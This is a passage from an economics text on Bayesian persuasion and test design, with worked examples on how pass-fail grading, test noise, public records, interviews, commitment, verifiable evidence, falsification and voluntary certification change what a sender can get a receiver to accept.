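Expected quality no longer determines whether the chair hires. If a report shows that quality is exactly 0.7, she never hires. If a report shows that quality is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1, the average is also 0.7, but an optimistic chair puts more weight on 1, expects about 0.83 and hires.

Guo and Shmaya prove that under the best signal, each type of chair hires when quality falls within an interval, and the optimistic chair's interval contains the pessimistic chair's. In a numerical solution of their example, the pessimistic chair hires when quality is between about 0.66 and 0.88, and the optimistic chair hires whenever it is above about 0.45. The theorist calls candidates in the inner interval "solid" and those on either side of it, in the rest of the optimistic chair's interval, "creative but also risky". He doesn't report exact quality, and he leaves the chair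 to judge the second group by her own evidence. This gets about 45 percent of candidates hired, compared with 37.5 percent under the best pass-fail rule that persuades both types (a cutoff of 0.625) and 41 percent under the best one aimed only at the optimistic chair (a cutoff of about 0.42).

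## How the precision of the score and outside information change the result

In the running example, the test's error has a standard deviation of 10. Changing the test's precision changes F, and therefore the cutoff and the number of candidates the sender can get accepted. The result also changes if the receiver learns something from another source, such as an interview or a public record.

### The running example with more and less noise

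Suppose only the noise changes and the receiver still requires an expected quality of 65. By the normal updating rule, a noisier test moves every candidate's expected quality closer to 60.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Reliability | Standard deviation of expected quality | Lowest raw score that passes | Expected quality at that score | Accepted under pass-fail | Accepted under full disclosure |
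|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 70% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.07 | 57.9 | 59.0 | 56% | 24% |
| 17.3 | 0.25 | 5 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 38% | 16% |

Each row comes from the same cutoff equation. In the last row, those who pass must average 5 points above the mean, which is one standard deviation of expected quality, so φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] must equal 1. That gives z = 0.303 and a cutoff of 60 + 5 × 0.303, or 61.5.

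The rule in the last row is still more lenient than the receiver's own standard, even though its raw cutoff is above 65. With a reliability of 0.25, expected quality rises by one point for every four raw points, so a candidate who scores 66.1 has an expected quality of only 61.5. Under full disclosure, the receiver would require a score of 80.

Pass-fail multiplies acceptances by about 2.3 in the first two rows and 2.4 in the third, so its relative advantage hardly depends on the test. But the number of extra acceptances falls from 39 to 22 per 100 candidates, because a noisy test identifies few candidates who are far enough above the acceptance bar to offset weaker candidates who also pass.

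### Why noise hurts the sender

A sender with error-free scores can imitate one with noisy scores. He adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 to each score, passes everyone whose altered score is at least 57.9, and gets 56 percent accepted. A sender with noisy scores can't do the reverse, because he can't remove the error already in them. More precise scores therefore can't make the sender worse off, as long as he decides how much of the precision to use.

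A sender who knows true quality does better by not imitating the rule based on noisy scores. Out of 100 candidates, that rule passes about 6 whose true quality is below 54.8 and fails about 20 whose true quality is above it. The sender who knows true quality fails the 6 and passes the 20, which raises acceptances from 56 to 70. The passing group averages 65 under both rules.

In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Strategic Communication*, Kolotilin (2012) illustrates the point with drug approval. A company that is allowed to test a drug on 500 people can choose to test it on 100.

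The argument depends on the sender's ability to commit. If he holds hard evidence and can't commit, the receiver's scepticism forces him to reveal everything, and precision may then hurt him. For example, a receiver with a threshold of 58 would accept everyone if she heard nothing. Under forced disclosure she accepts 66 percent of candidates with the noisiest test in the table, 61 percent with the middle one and 58 percent with the error-free one, because a more precise test shows more candidates to be below her threshold. If the sender has neither commitment nor evidence, the receiver doesn't believe him, so the precision of his test makes no difference.

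### When a better test is better for everyone

Kolotilin's 2015 article gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each side to gain from a change in information, and the thesis contains an early version with the proofs. The sender does at least as well under distribution F₂ as under F₁, whatever the receiver's threshold, if and only if the average expected quality of the top x percent of candidates is at least as high under F₂ for every x.

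If the top 56 percent average at least as much under F₂ as under F₁, a sender who could pass 56 percent under F₁ can also do so under F₂. If they average less under F₂, a receiver whose threshold equals this group's average under F₁ would accept 56 percent under F₁ but fewer under F₂. In the running example, the top 56 percent average 67.1 with no noise, 65 with the usual noise and 63.5 with the most noise. The same ranking holds for every other share, so the sender prefers the less noisy test at every threshold.

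A rise in this average can come from a more informative test, a better population, or both. The ranking, which economists call the increasing convex order, leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose a school can have either the usual test with a population whose mean quality is 60, or the noisiest test with a population whose mean quality is 62. If employers require 65, the school does better with the second option, which gets 63 percent of students accepted, against 56 percent with the first. If employers require 70, the second option gets only 14 percent accepted, against 19 percent, because few scores on a noisy test justify an expectation that high.

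The receiver is at least as well off under F₂ at every threshold if and only if F₂ has at least as high a mean. The precision of the sender's test doesn't matter to her, because his best rule leaves her no better off than if he disclosed nothing. In the running example, full disclosure would instead give her 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 points per candidate as the noise falls. If the receiver pays for a better test but doesn't control the reporting rule, the benefit goes to the sender.

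### Information that everyone can see

Public information has the opposite effect. Suppose each candidate has a public record, such as past examination results, that is exactly as informative as the test and has an independent error. The sender also sees the record and can set a different cutoff for each level of the record.

Based on the record alone, 24 percent of candidates have an expected quality of at least 65, so the receiver accepts them without a report and the sender discloses nothing more about them. The test can still change the expected quality of the other candidates, but with a standard deviation of only 4.08, because the record already gives some information about quality. The probability of passing is 54 percent for a candidate whose record implies an expected quality of 62, 27 percent for one at 60, and about 2 percent for one at 55.

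| What the receiver sees | Accepted | Receiver's gain per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail on the test, no record exists | 56% | 0 |
| Pass-fail on test and record together, record secret | 62% | 0 |
| Record public, pass-fail on the test | 43% | 1.0 |
| Record and test score both public | 27% | 1.35 |

The record raises the sender's acceptance rate from 56 to 62 percent if he controls the record and lowers the rate to 43 percent if he doesn't. The receiver gains nothing from the test but gets the full value of the record when it is public.

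The reason is again imitation. If the record were secret, the sender could publish it himself and then report on the test exactly as he does in the third row. So secrecy gives him every option he has when the record is public, and more. Kolotilin proves more generally that more precise public information lowers the sender's payoff and raises the receiver's. In the drug example, the public information comes from the tests the regulator requires, and each additional one leaves the company less choice over what its own tests reveal.

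The total gain may still fall. Kolotilin points out that a small amount of public information barely helps the receiver, because it hardly ever changes her decision, but it noticeably hurts the sender. If a social planner gives the sender's payoff even a small weight, a little public information can therefore be worse than none.

### A receiver with her own interview

Private evidence, which the sender never sees, has less predictable effects. Kolotilin shows this in his 2018 article with a school that wants an employer to hire its student. The student is good with probability 0.2 and bad otherwise. The employer gains 1 from hiring a good student and loses 1 from hiring a bad one, so she hires if the probability that he is good is at least 0.5.

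After seeing the grade, the employer interviews the student. The interview gives the right impression with probability p, whether the student is good or bad. It is uninformative at p = 0.5 and perfect at p = 1. The employer's impression acts like an uncertain threshold, except that it depends on the student's quality, because good students are more likely to make a good impression.

By Bayes' rule, an employer with a positive impression hires if the grade alone implies a probability of at least 1 − p. An employer with a negative impression needs at least p. The school therefore needs at most three grades:

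- A leaves the probability at exactly p, so the employer hires whatever her impression.
- B leaves it at exactly 1 − p, so she hires only if her impression is positive.
- C goes only to bad students, and she never hires them.

Good students are scarce, so the school favors the grade that yields more jobs per good student. A fraction p of students with an A are good, and an A always leads to a job. Only a fraction 1 − p of students with a B are good, but a B leads to a job with probability 2p(1 − p), the chance of a positive impression in a group with that mix. An A therefore yields 1/p jobs per good student, and a B yields 2p. These are equal at p = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The school awards A and C below that value of p, and B and C above it.

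The second change comes at p = 4/5, when the school has no students left to give a C. To put all the good students in the B group, it must give a B to a share 0.2/(1 − p) of the class, and this share reaches 1 at p = 4/5. With a better interview than this, an employer with a positive impression would hire even if the school said nothing. The school then gives everyone at least a B and uses the remaining good students to raise some of the class to an A.

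| Interview precision p | Grades awarded | Share hired | Employer's gain per 100 students | Share hired if the interview result is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A, C | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 0.60 | A, C | 33% | 6.7 | 40% |
| 0.70 | A, C | 29% | 11.4 | 40% |
| 0.75 | B, C | 30% | 0 | 40% |
| 0.80 | B for everyone | 32% | 0 | 40% |
| 0.90 | A, B | 28% | 10 | 30% |
| 1.00 | A, B | 20% | 20 | 20% |

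When p is between 0.707 and 0.8, the share hired is 0.4p, so a better interview helps the school. An employer with a positive impression becomes more confident in it, and so will hire on a weaker grade.

The employer's gain drops to zero when the school first changes its policy. Consider 1,000 students, 200 of them good. With p = 0.70, the school gives an A to all 200 and to 86 bad students, and the employer hires all 286. With p = 0.75, the school gives a B to the 200 good students and to 600 bad ones. After the interviews, the employer hires 150 good students and 150 bad ones, for no net gain.

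The employer's loss comes entirely from the less informative grades. If the school had kept its old grading policy when p rose from 0.70 to 0.75, she would have rejected A students who interviewed badly and gained 12.9 per 100 students instead of 11.4. The school's hires would have fallen to 17 percent, so it changes the policy. Her gain doesn't return to its level just below p = 0.707 until p reaches about 0.92.

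Kolotilin suggests that unreliable interviews may benefit employers because they lead schools to provide more informative transcripts. This requires the school to know how reliable the interview is and expect that not to change. An employer who could secretly improve her interview after the school had set its policy would want to do so.

The last column of the table covers the case where the school learns the interview result before it issues the grade. The school can then tailor the grade to each employer's impression, and the number of graduates hired never rises with p. For p below 0.707, the employer gains only because the school doesn't know her impression and must make an A convincing enough for a doubtful employer. An employer who can prove what she knows may lose this advantage, since in Kolotilin's thesis the sender elicits such evidence without giving anything up and then treats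 it as public.

Kolotilin proves that if quality takes only two values and the sender can't already get everything he wants, there are always two interviews such that the more informative one is better for the sender and worse for the receiver. Not every improvement in the interview has this effect. He notes an example by Bergemann and Morris in which the interview is equally accurate for good and bad candidates, as it is here, and the sender's payoff falls steadily as the interview becomes more precise. The reversal also occurs only at intermediate precision. With any interview, the school does at least as well as with a perfect one and no better than with none, and the opposite holds for the employer.

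### When the sender decides how much data to collect

So far, the sender has received his score for free and blurred it as he liked, but many senders can do neither. A pharmaceutical company, for example, pays for each participant in a trial, and the regulator sees the data, but the company can choose how much data to collect. Patil and Salant (2024), in *Optimal sample sizes and statistical decision rules*, study a designer who chooses only how many yes-or-no observations the decision-maker gets. Ball and Espin-Sanchez (2021), in *Experimental Persuasion*, compare a sender limited to the experiments he can run with one who can also commit to garble the outcome.

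In the running example, a sender can double the acceptance rate just by choosing when to stop collecting data. Suppose that data on a candidate arrive gradually and are free to collect, and that everyone watches the expected quality move up and down from 60. The sender stops as soon as it reaches 65, and otherwise continues until the candidate's true quality is clear. A path that reaches 65 would be equally likely to end above or below that level if he let it run, so twice as many paths reach 65 as would end above it. The sender therefore gets 62 percent of candidates accepted, compared with 31 percent under full disclosure. If he could blur the final result instead, he would get 70 percent.

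In *Designing persuasive experiments*, Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) show that a company with no restrictions on its design would stop its trial and seek approval as soon as the regulator became willing to approve. The regulator would then be exactly indifferent between approving and rejecting, as the receiver is after a pass under the best pass-fail rule. As a remedy, they propose a minimum on expected welfare. Before the trial starts, the regulator announces how much benefit a design must yield on average, weighting each possible result by its chance and assuming she makes the best decision after it. She clears any design that meets the minimum, and the company chooses the one it likes best. She doesn't need to know the company's costs or profits, which it would have reason to misstate, and the same rule can apply to every company.

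If the receiver requires a minimum gain, the sender must raise the cutoff of the pass-fail rule with a free test. Suppose the receiver in the running example requires a gain of 0.5 points per candidate, half of what full disclosure would give her. The sender must then raise the lowest passing score from 57.9 to about 61.4, which reduces acceptances from 56 to 46 percent and raises the passing group's average from 65 to 66.1.

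In Adusumilli and Vemulapati's model, the company also pays a constant cost per observation, receives a fixed benefit from approval, and shares a normal prior about the treatment effect with the regulator. They find that the company divides participants between treatment and control in the way that reduces uncertainty fastest, regardless of either side's preferences, so the conflict of interest affects only when the trial stops.

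The company stops the trial to seek approval when the expected effect rises to an upper boundary, and gives up when it falls to a lower one. Both boundaries move towards zero as data accumulate, because later observations change the estimate less. The company gains from approval even if the drug does little, so it has reason to continue after bad early results. The approval boundary is therefore never further from zero than the rejection boundary. A stricter welfare minimum moves both boundaries away from zero. But after a certain point in the trial the approval boundary is exactly zero, and the company again stops as soon as the regulator is indifferent, so the minimum limits persuasion early in the trial but does not remove it later.

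The model is calibrated to clinical trials with a median of 300 participants, a cost of $41,000 per participant and a fixed benefit from approval of $46.3 million. The minimum is the expected welfare from a conventional trial with 300 participants. The company can meet it with 48 percent fewer participants on average, which saves nearly $6 million. The benefit figure is rough, obtained by scaling down an estimate of a drug's total value to its maker, but halving or doubling it barely moves the boundaries.

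If the regulator instead raises the minimum until the average trial again has 300 participants, welfare rises by only 3.2 percent. Under the assumed prior, a trial that revealed the true effect exactly would yield only about 5 percent more welfare than the conventional one. The savings in participants are also measured against a trial of fixed size, so any design that allows early stopping would achieve some of them, even without a welfare minimum.

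## Whether the sender can keep the rule and the score stays honest

Like the prosecutor, the sender in the running example would gain by reporting a pass for every candidate who fails. A receiver who expected this would ignore the report and reject everyone.

The analysis so far assumes that the sender commits to the pass-fail rule and that the rule does not affect the scores. However, candidates who know the rule may cheat, skip the test or work harder.

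### What can hold a sender to his rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is a reasonable approximation. The law can impose it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Prosecutors would volunteer the unfavourable evidence anyway. Contracts and reputation can also work, as when a university department follows fixed rules about what it collects for a tenure review. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy even though it sees every mark. Major biomedical journals consider publishing a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft-drink maker that runs a public taste test needs no promise, because the audience sees the result.

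Some of these arrangements protect only part of the rule. Registration fixes the design of a trial but does not ensure that the company reports the results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a count of 4,209 trials that owed results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, of which only 41 percent reported within the required year. The *Brady* rule can even weaken the prosecutor's control, because if an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor has to report testimony he never chose to collect.

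Concealment alone does no harm if the receiver knows which test the sender ran. Suppose the test produces only "pass" or "fail", and the sender sees the result privately. He can show it, hide it or describe it vaguely, but he can't forge it. He will show every pass, so the receiver treats anything else as a fail, and the outcome is the same as with full commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this holds for any preferences and any prior.

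They also show that a sender who has used his best signal never wants to look for more information. In the running example, learning a failed candidate's exact score would put his expected quality at 59 at most, so the receiver would still reject him, and she already accepts the candidates who pass. This result assumes that the sender can never learn more than the score. Suppose instead that he can secretly repeat the test, with fresh noise, and hide bad results. A candidate who scored 57 has an expected quality of 58.5. A second score of 78 or more would raise it to at least 65, and the chance of that is about 6 percent. The sender would therefore retest candidates who failed, and the receiver would have to take this into account.

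Dai and colleagues study a sender who publicly commits to a first test and reports its result. He may then run more tests in private, up to a limit that only he knows, and show whichever results he likes. For a broad class of payoffs, he is sure to do as well as he would under full commitment, whatever the receiver believes about his limit, if and only if his best first test never leaves the receiver with a belief that he could improve by showing more results. When the receiver chooses between accepting and rejecting, the best pass-fail signal meets this condition, because a pass already wins acceptance and a fail makes the receiver certain that rejection is right.

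The condition can fail when the receiver has three options. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver's three actions give the sender 0, 2 or 3. She takes the middle action if she thinks the chance of a good state is at least 1/3, and the top one if she thinks it is at least 2/3. If that chance starts below 1/3, the sender's best test either convinces her that the state is bad or raises her belief to exactly 1/3. At 1/3, he could privately run a decisive test and show the result only if it were good. If she hears nothing more, she suspects bad news, her belief drops below 1/3, and she takes the action that gives him 0. If she knew exactly how many tests he could run, he could avoid this by running that many uninformative ones and showing her all of them.

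### A published pass rate

Outsiders can rarely watch a school apply its grading policy, but they can often count the grades. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a sender who can secretly change which candidates get which reports, as long as the share of each report stays as announced. They call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain from any such change.

A sender who values all acceptances equally can credibly announce any policy. In the running example, he publishes a pass rate of 56 percent. If he passes a weak candidate in place of a strong one, he gets the same number of acceptances, so he has no reason to cheat.

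The result changes if the sender cares which candidates the receiver accepts. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, 30 of a dealer's 100 cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is good with probability at least 0.5. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. His best rule under commitment passes the 30 good cars and 30 bad ones. If buyers can see only the pass rate of 60 percent, he gains by failing all the good cars and passing 60 bad ones, because he sells just as many cars and keeps the good ones. Buyers who foresee this buy nothing, and no informative policy is credible. A school that gets 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one would lose from such a swap, so publishing the pass rate is enough to keep it to its rule.

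A sender with favourites has a problem similar to the dealer's, even if the favourites are no weaker than other candidates. He would pass them whatever they scored and fail some better candidates to keep the pass rate unchanged. Under the best rule, the average score of those who pass is exactly 65, so even a few swaps push it below 65. A receiver who knows that the sender has favourites will accept a pass only if the cutoff is higher.

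### Evidence in place of a promise

The sender may need no commitment if he can prove what he says. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) considers a sender who already knows the state and has promised nothing. He can make any true statement about the state, however vague. The receiver chooses yes or no, the state varies continuously, and the sender wants a yes whatever the state is.

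Suppose expected quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.7. In one equilibrium, the sender proves "at least 0.4" whenever that is true and otherwise says "below 0.4". The receiver accepts after the first statement, because the average is then 0.7, and rejects after the second. The acceptance rate is 60 percent, the same as under commitment. A sender with a candidate at 0.3 can't claim "at least 0.4". If he says "at least 0.2" instead, the receiver assumes the candidate is one she would reject.

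In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, this kind of scepticism forces the seller to disclose everything. Their buyers choose how much to buy, so a seller with slightly better goods always gains by proving it. When an employer can only hire or reject, a candidate at 0.9 gets the same outcome as a candidate at 0.5 with the same report, so the stronger candidate has no reason to prove that his score is higher.

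Titova proves that a set of accepted candidates can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. It must contain everyone the receiver would accept on seeing the exact score, since the sender could otherwise reveal that score. Its average score must also be high enough for her to accept the group. In the uniform example, every cutoff from 0.4 to 0.7 meets both conditions, so the acceptance rate can be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. The sender's worst equilibrium is full disclosure, with a cutoff of 0.7, and his best is the persuasion outcome, with a cutoff of 0.4. A committed sender picks the best one when he announces his rule. A sender who relies on evidence gets it only if the receiver accepts "at least 0.4", and there is no reason in the model for her to accept that statement rather than require "at least 0.7".

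The result also requires a finely graded state. In the prosecutor's case, the only vague statement is "guilty or innocent", which is true of everyone, so he does no better than with full disclosure.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), a later and more general paper with the same title, gives the exact condition for any finite number of actions. The sender can match his commitment payoff if and only if some best rule under commitment uses no lottery and never leaves him worse off than revealing the state would. Such a rule always exists when there are two actions and the state is continuous. If scores are discrete, he may have to give up the lottery at the cutoff, which matters less the finer the scores are.

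In the earlier example with five equally likely results and a threshold of 52, the committed sender passes the candidates at 50 and 60 and a random half of those at 40. Without commitment, he would ignore the lottery and pass every candidate at 40, and the average score of those who pass would fall below 52. He can therefore pass only the candidates at 50 and 60, so 40 percent of candidates are accepted instead of 50 percent.

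With three or more actions, the sender can be tempted to reveal the score even without a lottery. A school might want to group a student who deserves a senior post with weaker students so that all of them get junior posts, but it would then break up the group by proving that student's score. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that the sender's best equilibrium balances favourable actions against this temptation, and that it often pools states that are not next to each other. Such a rule can still do as well for the sender as the best rule under commitment. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender's best rule gives the most favourable report to qualities between 8/48 and 11/48 and to those above 21/48. A sender with evidence can prove that quality lies in one of these two ranges, which include everyone who would earn the top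 action under full disclosure.

These results depend heavily on what the sender can prove. An examination board might certify "58 or more" without giving the score. But if a candidate can only show an exact transcript or nothing, the receiver can't accept candidates who stay silent. If she did, every candidate below her threshold would stay silent, and the average score among silent candidates would be too low to justify accepting them. In the running example, this leads to full disclosure, and the receiver accepts 24 candidates in 100.

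### Tests that nobody else sees

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, model a sender with even less commitment. He does not know the state, and he designs and runs his tests in private. The receiver knows only how likely he is to be able to run one test, two tests and so on, and she sees only the results he shows her. He still can't forge a result or misdescribe the test behind it.

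They show that the sender can still match the commitment payoff if he can always run at least one test and wants the same action in every state. For other senders, it is enough that the receiver has an action that punishes unexpected disclosures. The sender makes each test stricter than the best rule under commitment, so that when he picks the best of several results, the overall rule is exactly as lenient as that best rule.

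In one example, half of all products are good, and a buyer adopts a product if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. Out of 60 good and 60 bad products, a company that could commit to its pass-fail rule would pass all the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. Now suppose companies can't commit, and half of them can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. Each company uses a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass with probability 1/5. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows one pass if it gets any.

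| Tests the company can run | Share of companies | Chance that a bad product gets at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% |
| Average over all companies | | 33% |

One-third of the bad products, or 20, end up with a pass to show, just as under commitment. The buyer adopts a product with a pass because she believes it has a 75 percent chance of being good. A single pass taken at face value would imply 83 percent, but she knows that the company may have hidden failures.

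The proof shows that this is one possible equilibrium, and others may be worse for the company. The match can also fail if the company may be unable to run any test. Arieli and Stewart prove that the company can then get the commitment payoff only if, at every quality level, the commitment rule rejects products at least as often as the company is unable to test. The best pass-fail rule never rejects a good product, so any chance of having no test prevents an exact match. The loss is small, however. If 5 percent of companies can't test, the others can behave as before while the buyer rejects anyone who shows nothing, and adoption falls from 67 to 63 percent.

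### When the sender can falsify the input

A sender who can't change the report may still be able to change what goes into the test. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that cut emissions only under test conditions. In *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2018), the receiver's side designs the test instead of the sender, who then chooses how often to disguise a bad item as a good one. The receiver observes that rate before she decides, and disguising carries no direct penalty.

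Suppose that 30 of 100 items are good and that the receiver approves an item if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. An error-free pass-fail test would pass only the 30 good items. But if the sender disguises 3/7 of the bad items, 30 of them pass too, and the receiver is just willing to approve all 60. Falsification has turned the error-free test into the investigation the prosecutor would choose, and the receiver gains nothing from it. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the sender can do this to any sufficiently informative test with two results.

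A third grade can protect her. This version of their idea is easy to check by hand:

| Grade | Good items | Bad items | Chance that the item is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Fail | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If the sender is honest, the receiver approves A and B, 40 items in all. If he disguises even a few bad items, they become more likely to get a B, the chance that a B is good drops below 0.5, and she rejects every B, leaving him only the As. He can disguise at most 3/7 of the bad items without losing the As too. That puts 20 bad items among the As and again gives him 40 approvals. He gains nothing by cheating, and she keeps a surplus of 20 good items out of a possible 30.

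If the designer merged A and B into one "pass", the sender would disguise a third of the bad items and take the whole surplus. The usual argument that two reports are enough for two options fails here because the grades also deter cheating. The best test for the receiver has one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. Good items never fail, some bad ones pass, and the receiver gets at least half of what perfect information would give her. If cheating is expensive enough, an error-free test works. The main analysis assumes that the receiver can observe the rate of falsification, but Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the same test remains best when she can't, if the sender has very many items.

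*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes later work by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which falsification is costly. The best design in that case sets the passing standard above the level at which a candidate truly qualifies, so even qualified candidates have to inflate their results to pass.

### When the test is voluntary

A certifier that isn't trying to persuade anyone may also choose pass-fail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, study a certifier that wants to minimize the average squared error in the public's estimates of quality. Each firm knows its own quality and can apply for a certificate at a cost *c*. Its payoff is the quality the public expects of it, minus *c* if it applies.

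Suppose that quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and that *c* is 0.4. If the certifier reports exact scores, only firms at 0.8 or more apply, and the firms that stay out have an average quality of 0.4. A firm at 0.7 stays out because it would get 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 by applying and gets 0.4 by staying out. Under a pass-fail rule with a cutoff of 0.5, firms that pass have an average quality of 0.75, so the same firm gets 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35 by applying, against 0.25 for staying out.

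| Scheme | Share of firms certified | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | 0% | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass-fail (cutoff 0.5) | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact scores from 0.8 | 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen call the scheme in the last row honours grading. They prove that the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honours, never exact grading. Pass-fail is best, for example, when poor quality is more common than good quality and certificates are expensive. In that case, revealing the best firms would lower the average quality of firms with an ordinary pass, so fewer middling firms would apply.

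None of this is persuasion, because a firm's payoff here is linear in expected quality. Expected quality must average to the prior mean, so no reporting rule can raise firms' average standing. Honours grading also reveals the best scores, which upper censorship hides. If testing became compulsory, a certifier that wants accuracy would switch to exact scores, while a sender who wants acceptances would keep pass-fail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary eco-labels in OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all 5 compulsory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use.

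### When candidates can improve

A pass mark also gives candidates a reason to improve. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, study a selector who wants high quality and commits to a selection rule, which may be random. Candidates then decide whether to put effort into a real improvement in their quality.

Suppose that candidates will improve by up to 10 points to be selected, and that the selector's own standard is 65. With a cutoff of 65, candidates who start between 55 and 65 all improve to exactly 65, so she gains nothing from them. With a cutoff of 66, she loses the candidates who start between 55 and 56, who were worth nothing to her, and the others who improve are now worth a point each. The best cutoff is therefore above her own standard, and it falls as improvement becomes harder.

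Augias and Perez-Richet show that a fixed pass mark is better for her than a rule that selects better candidates with higher probability, provided that the density of starting quality falls over the range above her standard, the cost of improvement is quadratic and her payoff is linear in quality. The random rule gives candidates already above the mark a reason to improve, but it rejects some candidates who have invested and discourages weaker ones who would have worked to reach a fixed mark. Under these conditions, that loss always outweighs the extra effort at the top.

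The pass mark's position thus helps distinguish this reason from persuasion. A sender who wants acceptances sets the mark below the receiver's standard, whereas a selector who wants effort sets it above her own standard, so everyone who passes exceeds that standard.

The result differs in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2024), where a market pays candidates for their expected quality. Exact scores already reward every extra point there, and a school that wants to maximize learning uses a minimum standard to push some students further. Among rules without randomness, pass-fail is best if students' abilities are concentrated towards the top of the range. The pass mark is then so high that even the most able student has to do more than they would under exact scores. If abilities cluster around a middle value, the school should hide scores below a minimum and reveal those above it,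 which is the reverse of upper censorship.

A designer who cares about effort must also decide what to measure. In *Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025), output depends on ability multiplied by effort. If a pass requires an output of 60, someone with an ability of 2 needs 30 units of effort and someone with an ability of 3 needs only 20, so the people whose effort is most productive do the least. A test of effort alone removes this advantage but doesn't guarantee any level of output. If the market expects little from certified people, it pays them little, so nobody makes the effort and no evidence corrects the belief. A designer who wants to rule out that outcome does best to pass anyone who reaches a high output mark, and anyone who reaches a lower mark and also shows a required amount of effort.

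## When beliefs or reasoning differ from the model

Under the best rule, a pass leaves the receiver in the running example exactly at her threshold of 65. Even a small mistake by the sender about that threshold or her beliefs can therefore lead her to reject every time.

### The price of a safety margin

Suppose the sender sets the cutoff believing that the receiver requires an expected quality of 65, but she actually requires 66. Candidates who pass average 65, so she rejects them all. Upper censorship fails too, because every score it reveals implies an expected quality below 59. If the sender had published all the scores, the receiver would have accepted 20 percent of candidates.

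To persuade a receiver who requires 66, the sender has to raise the lowest passing score from 57.9 to 61.1, which cuts the share who pass from 56 to 47 percent.

| Threshold the sender prepares for | Lowest passing score | Accepted if she requires 65 | Accepted if she requires 66 | Accepted if she requires 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 57.9 | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 66 | 61.1 | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| 67 | 64.1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
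| None (full disclosure) | | 24% | 20% | 16% |

Each point of margin reduces acceptances by 8 or 9 per 100 candidates. If the threshold is either 65 or 66, the sender should prepare for 66 once he thinks its probability is above about 16 percent. As the analysis of uncertain thresholds showed, a sender can plan for several possible thresholds if he can assign them probabilities, but he is at greater risk if he is sure of the wrong one.

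A receiver with slightly different beliefs causes the same problem. If she thinks the population averages 59 instead of 60, she expects a quality of 64.3 after a pass and rejects. She also rejects if she agrees about the average and spread of scores but thinks the test's reliability is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Those who pass have an average score of 70, so she expects a quality of 60 + 0.45 × 10 = 64.5.

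### A receiver with a different prior

A sender who knows that the receiver disagrees with him can allow for it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) assumes that the two openly disagree about how likely each state is, that neither rules out any state, and that they agree about how the experiment works. They then learn the same thing from a report and differ only in their priors, so the sender can calculate the receiver's posterior from his own for any experiment.

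Suppose the prosecutor thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge thinks 20 percent. Her odds of guilt after any report are then 7/12 of his, so to bring her to even odds he needs a report that would bring him to odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of 0.63. A more doubtful judge is therefore equivalent to a judge with a higher threshold. The prosecutor's best investigation labels a quarter of the innocent "guilty", down from 3/7 when both think 30 percent are guilty. He expects convictions in 47.5 percent of cases, while she expects them in 40 percent.

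Disagreement changes how likely the sender thinks each of the receiver's posterior beliefs is, but Alonso and Câmara prove that it does not enlarge the set of posteriors he can produce. The receiver's posteriors still average to her prior under the probabilities she assigns to them, but may not under his.

In their main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without a pilot study, the bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, so his effort is 1.7. If a study revealed the true benefit, his effort would equal it, and the politician expects that to average only 1.1. She would therefore prefer no study to one that revealed the truth.

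She does best with a study that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83, because he thinks a benefit of 2 is far more likely than a benefit of 1. She thinks the second result has a 90 percent chance, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He gives it a 60 percent chance, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as without the study. If they had the same prior, no study could have helped her.

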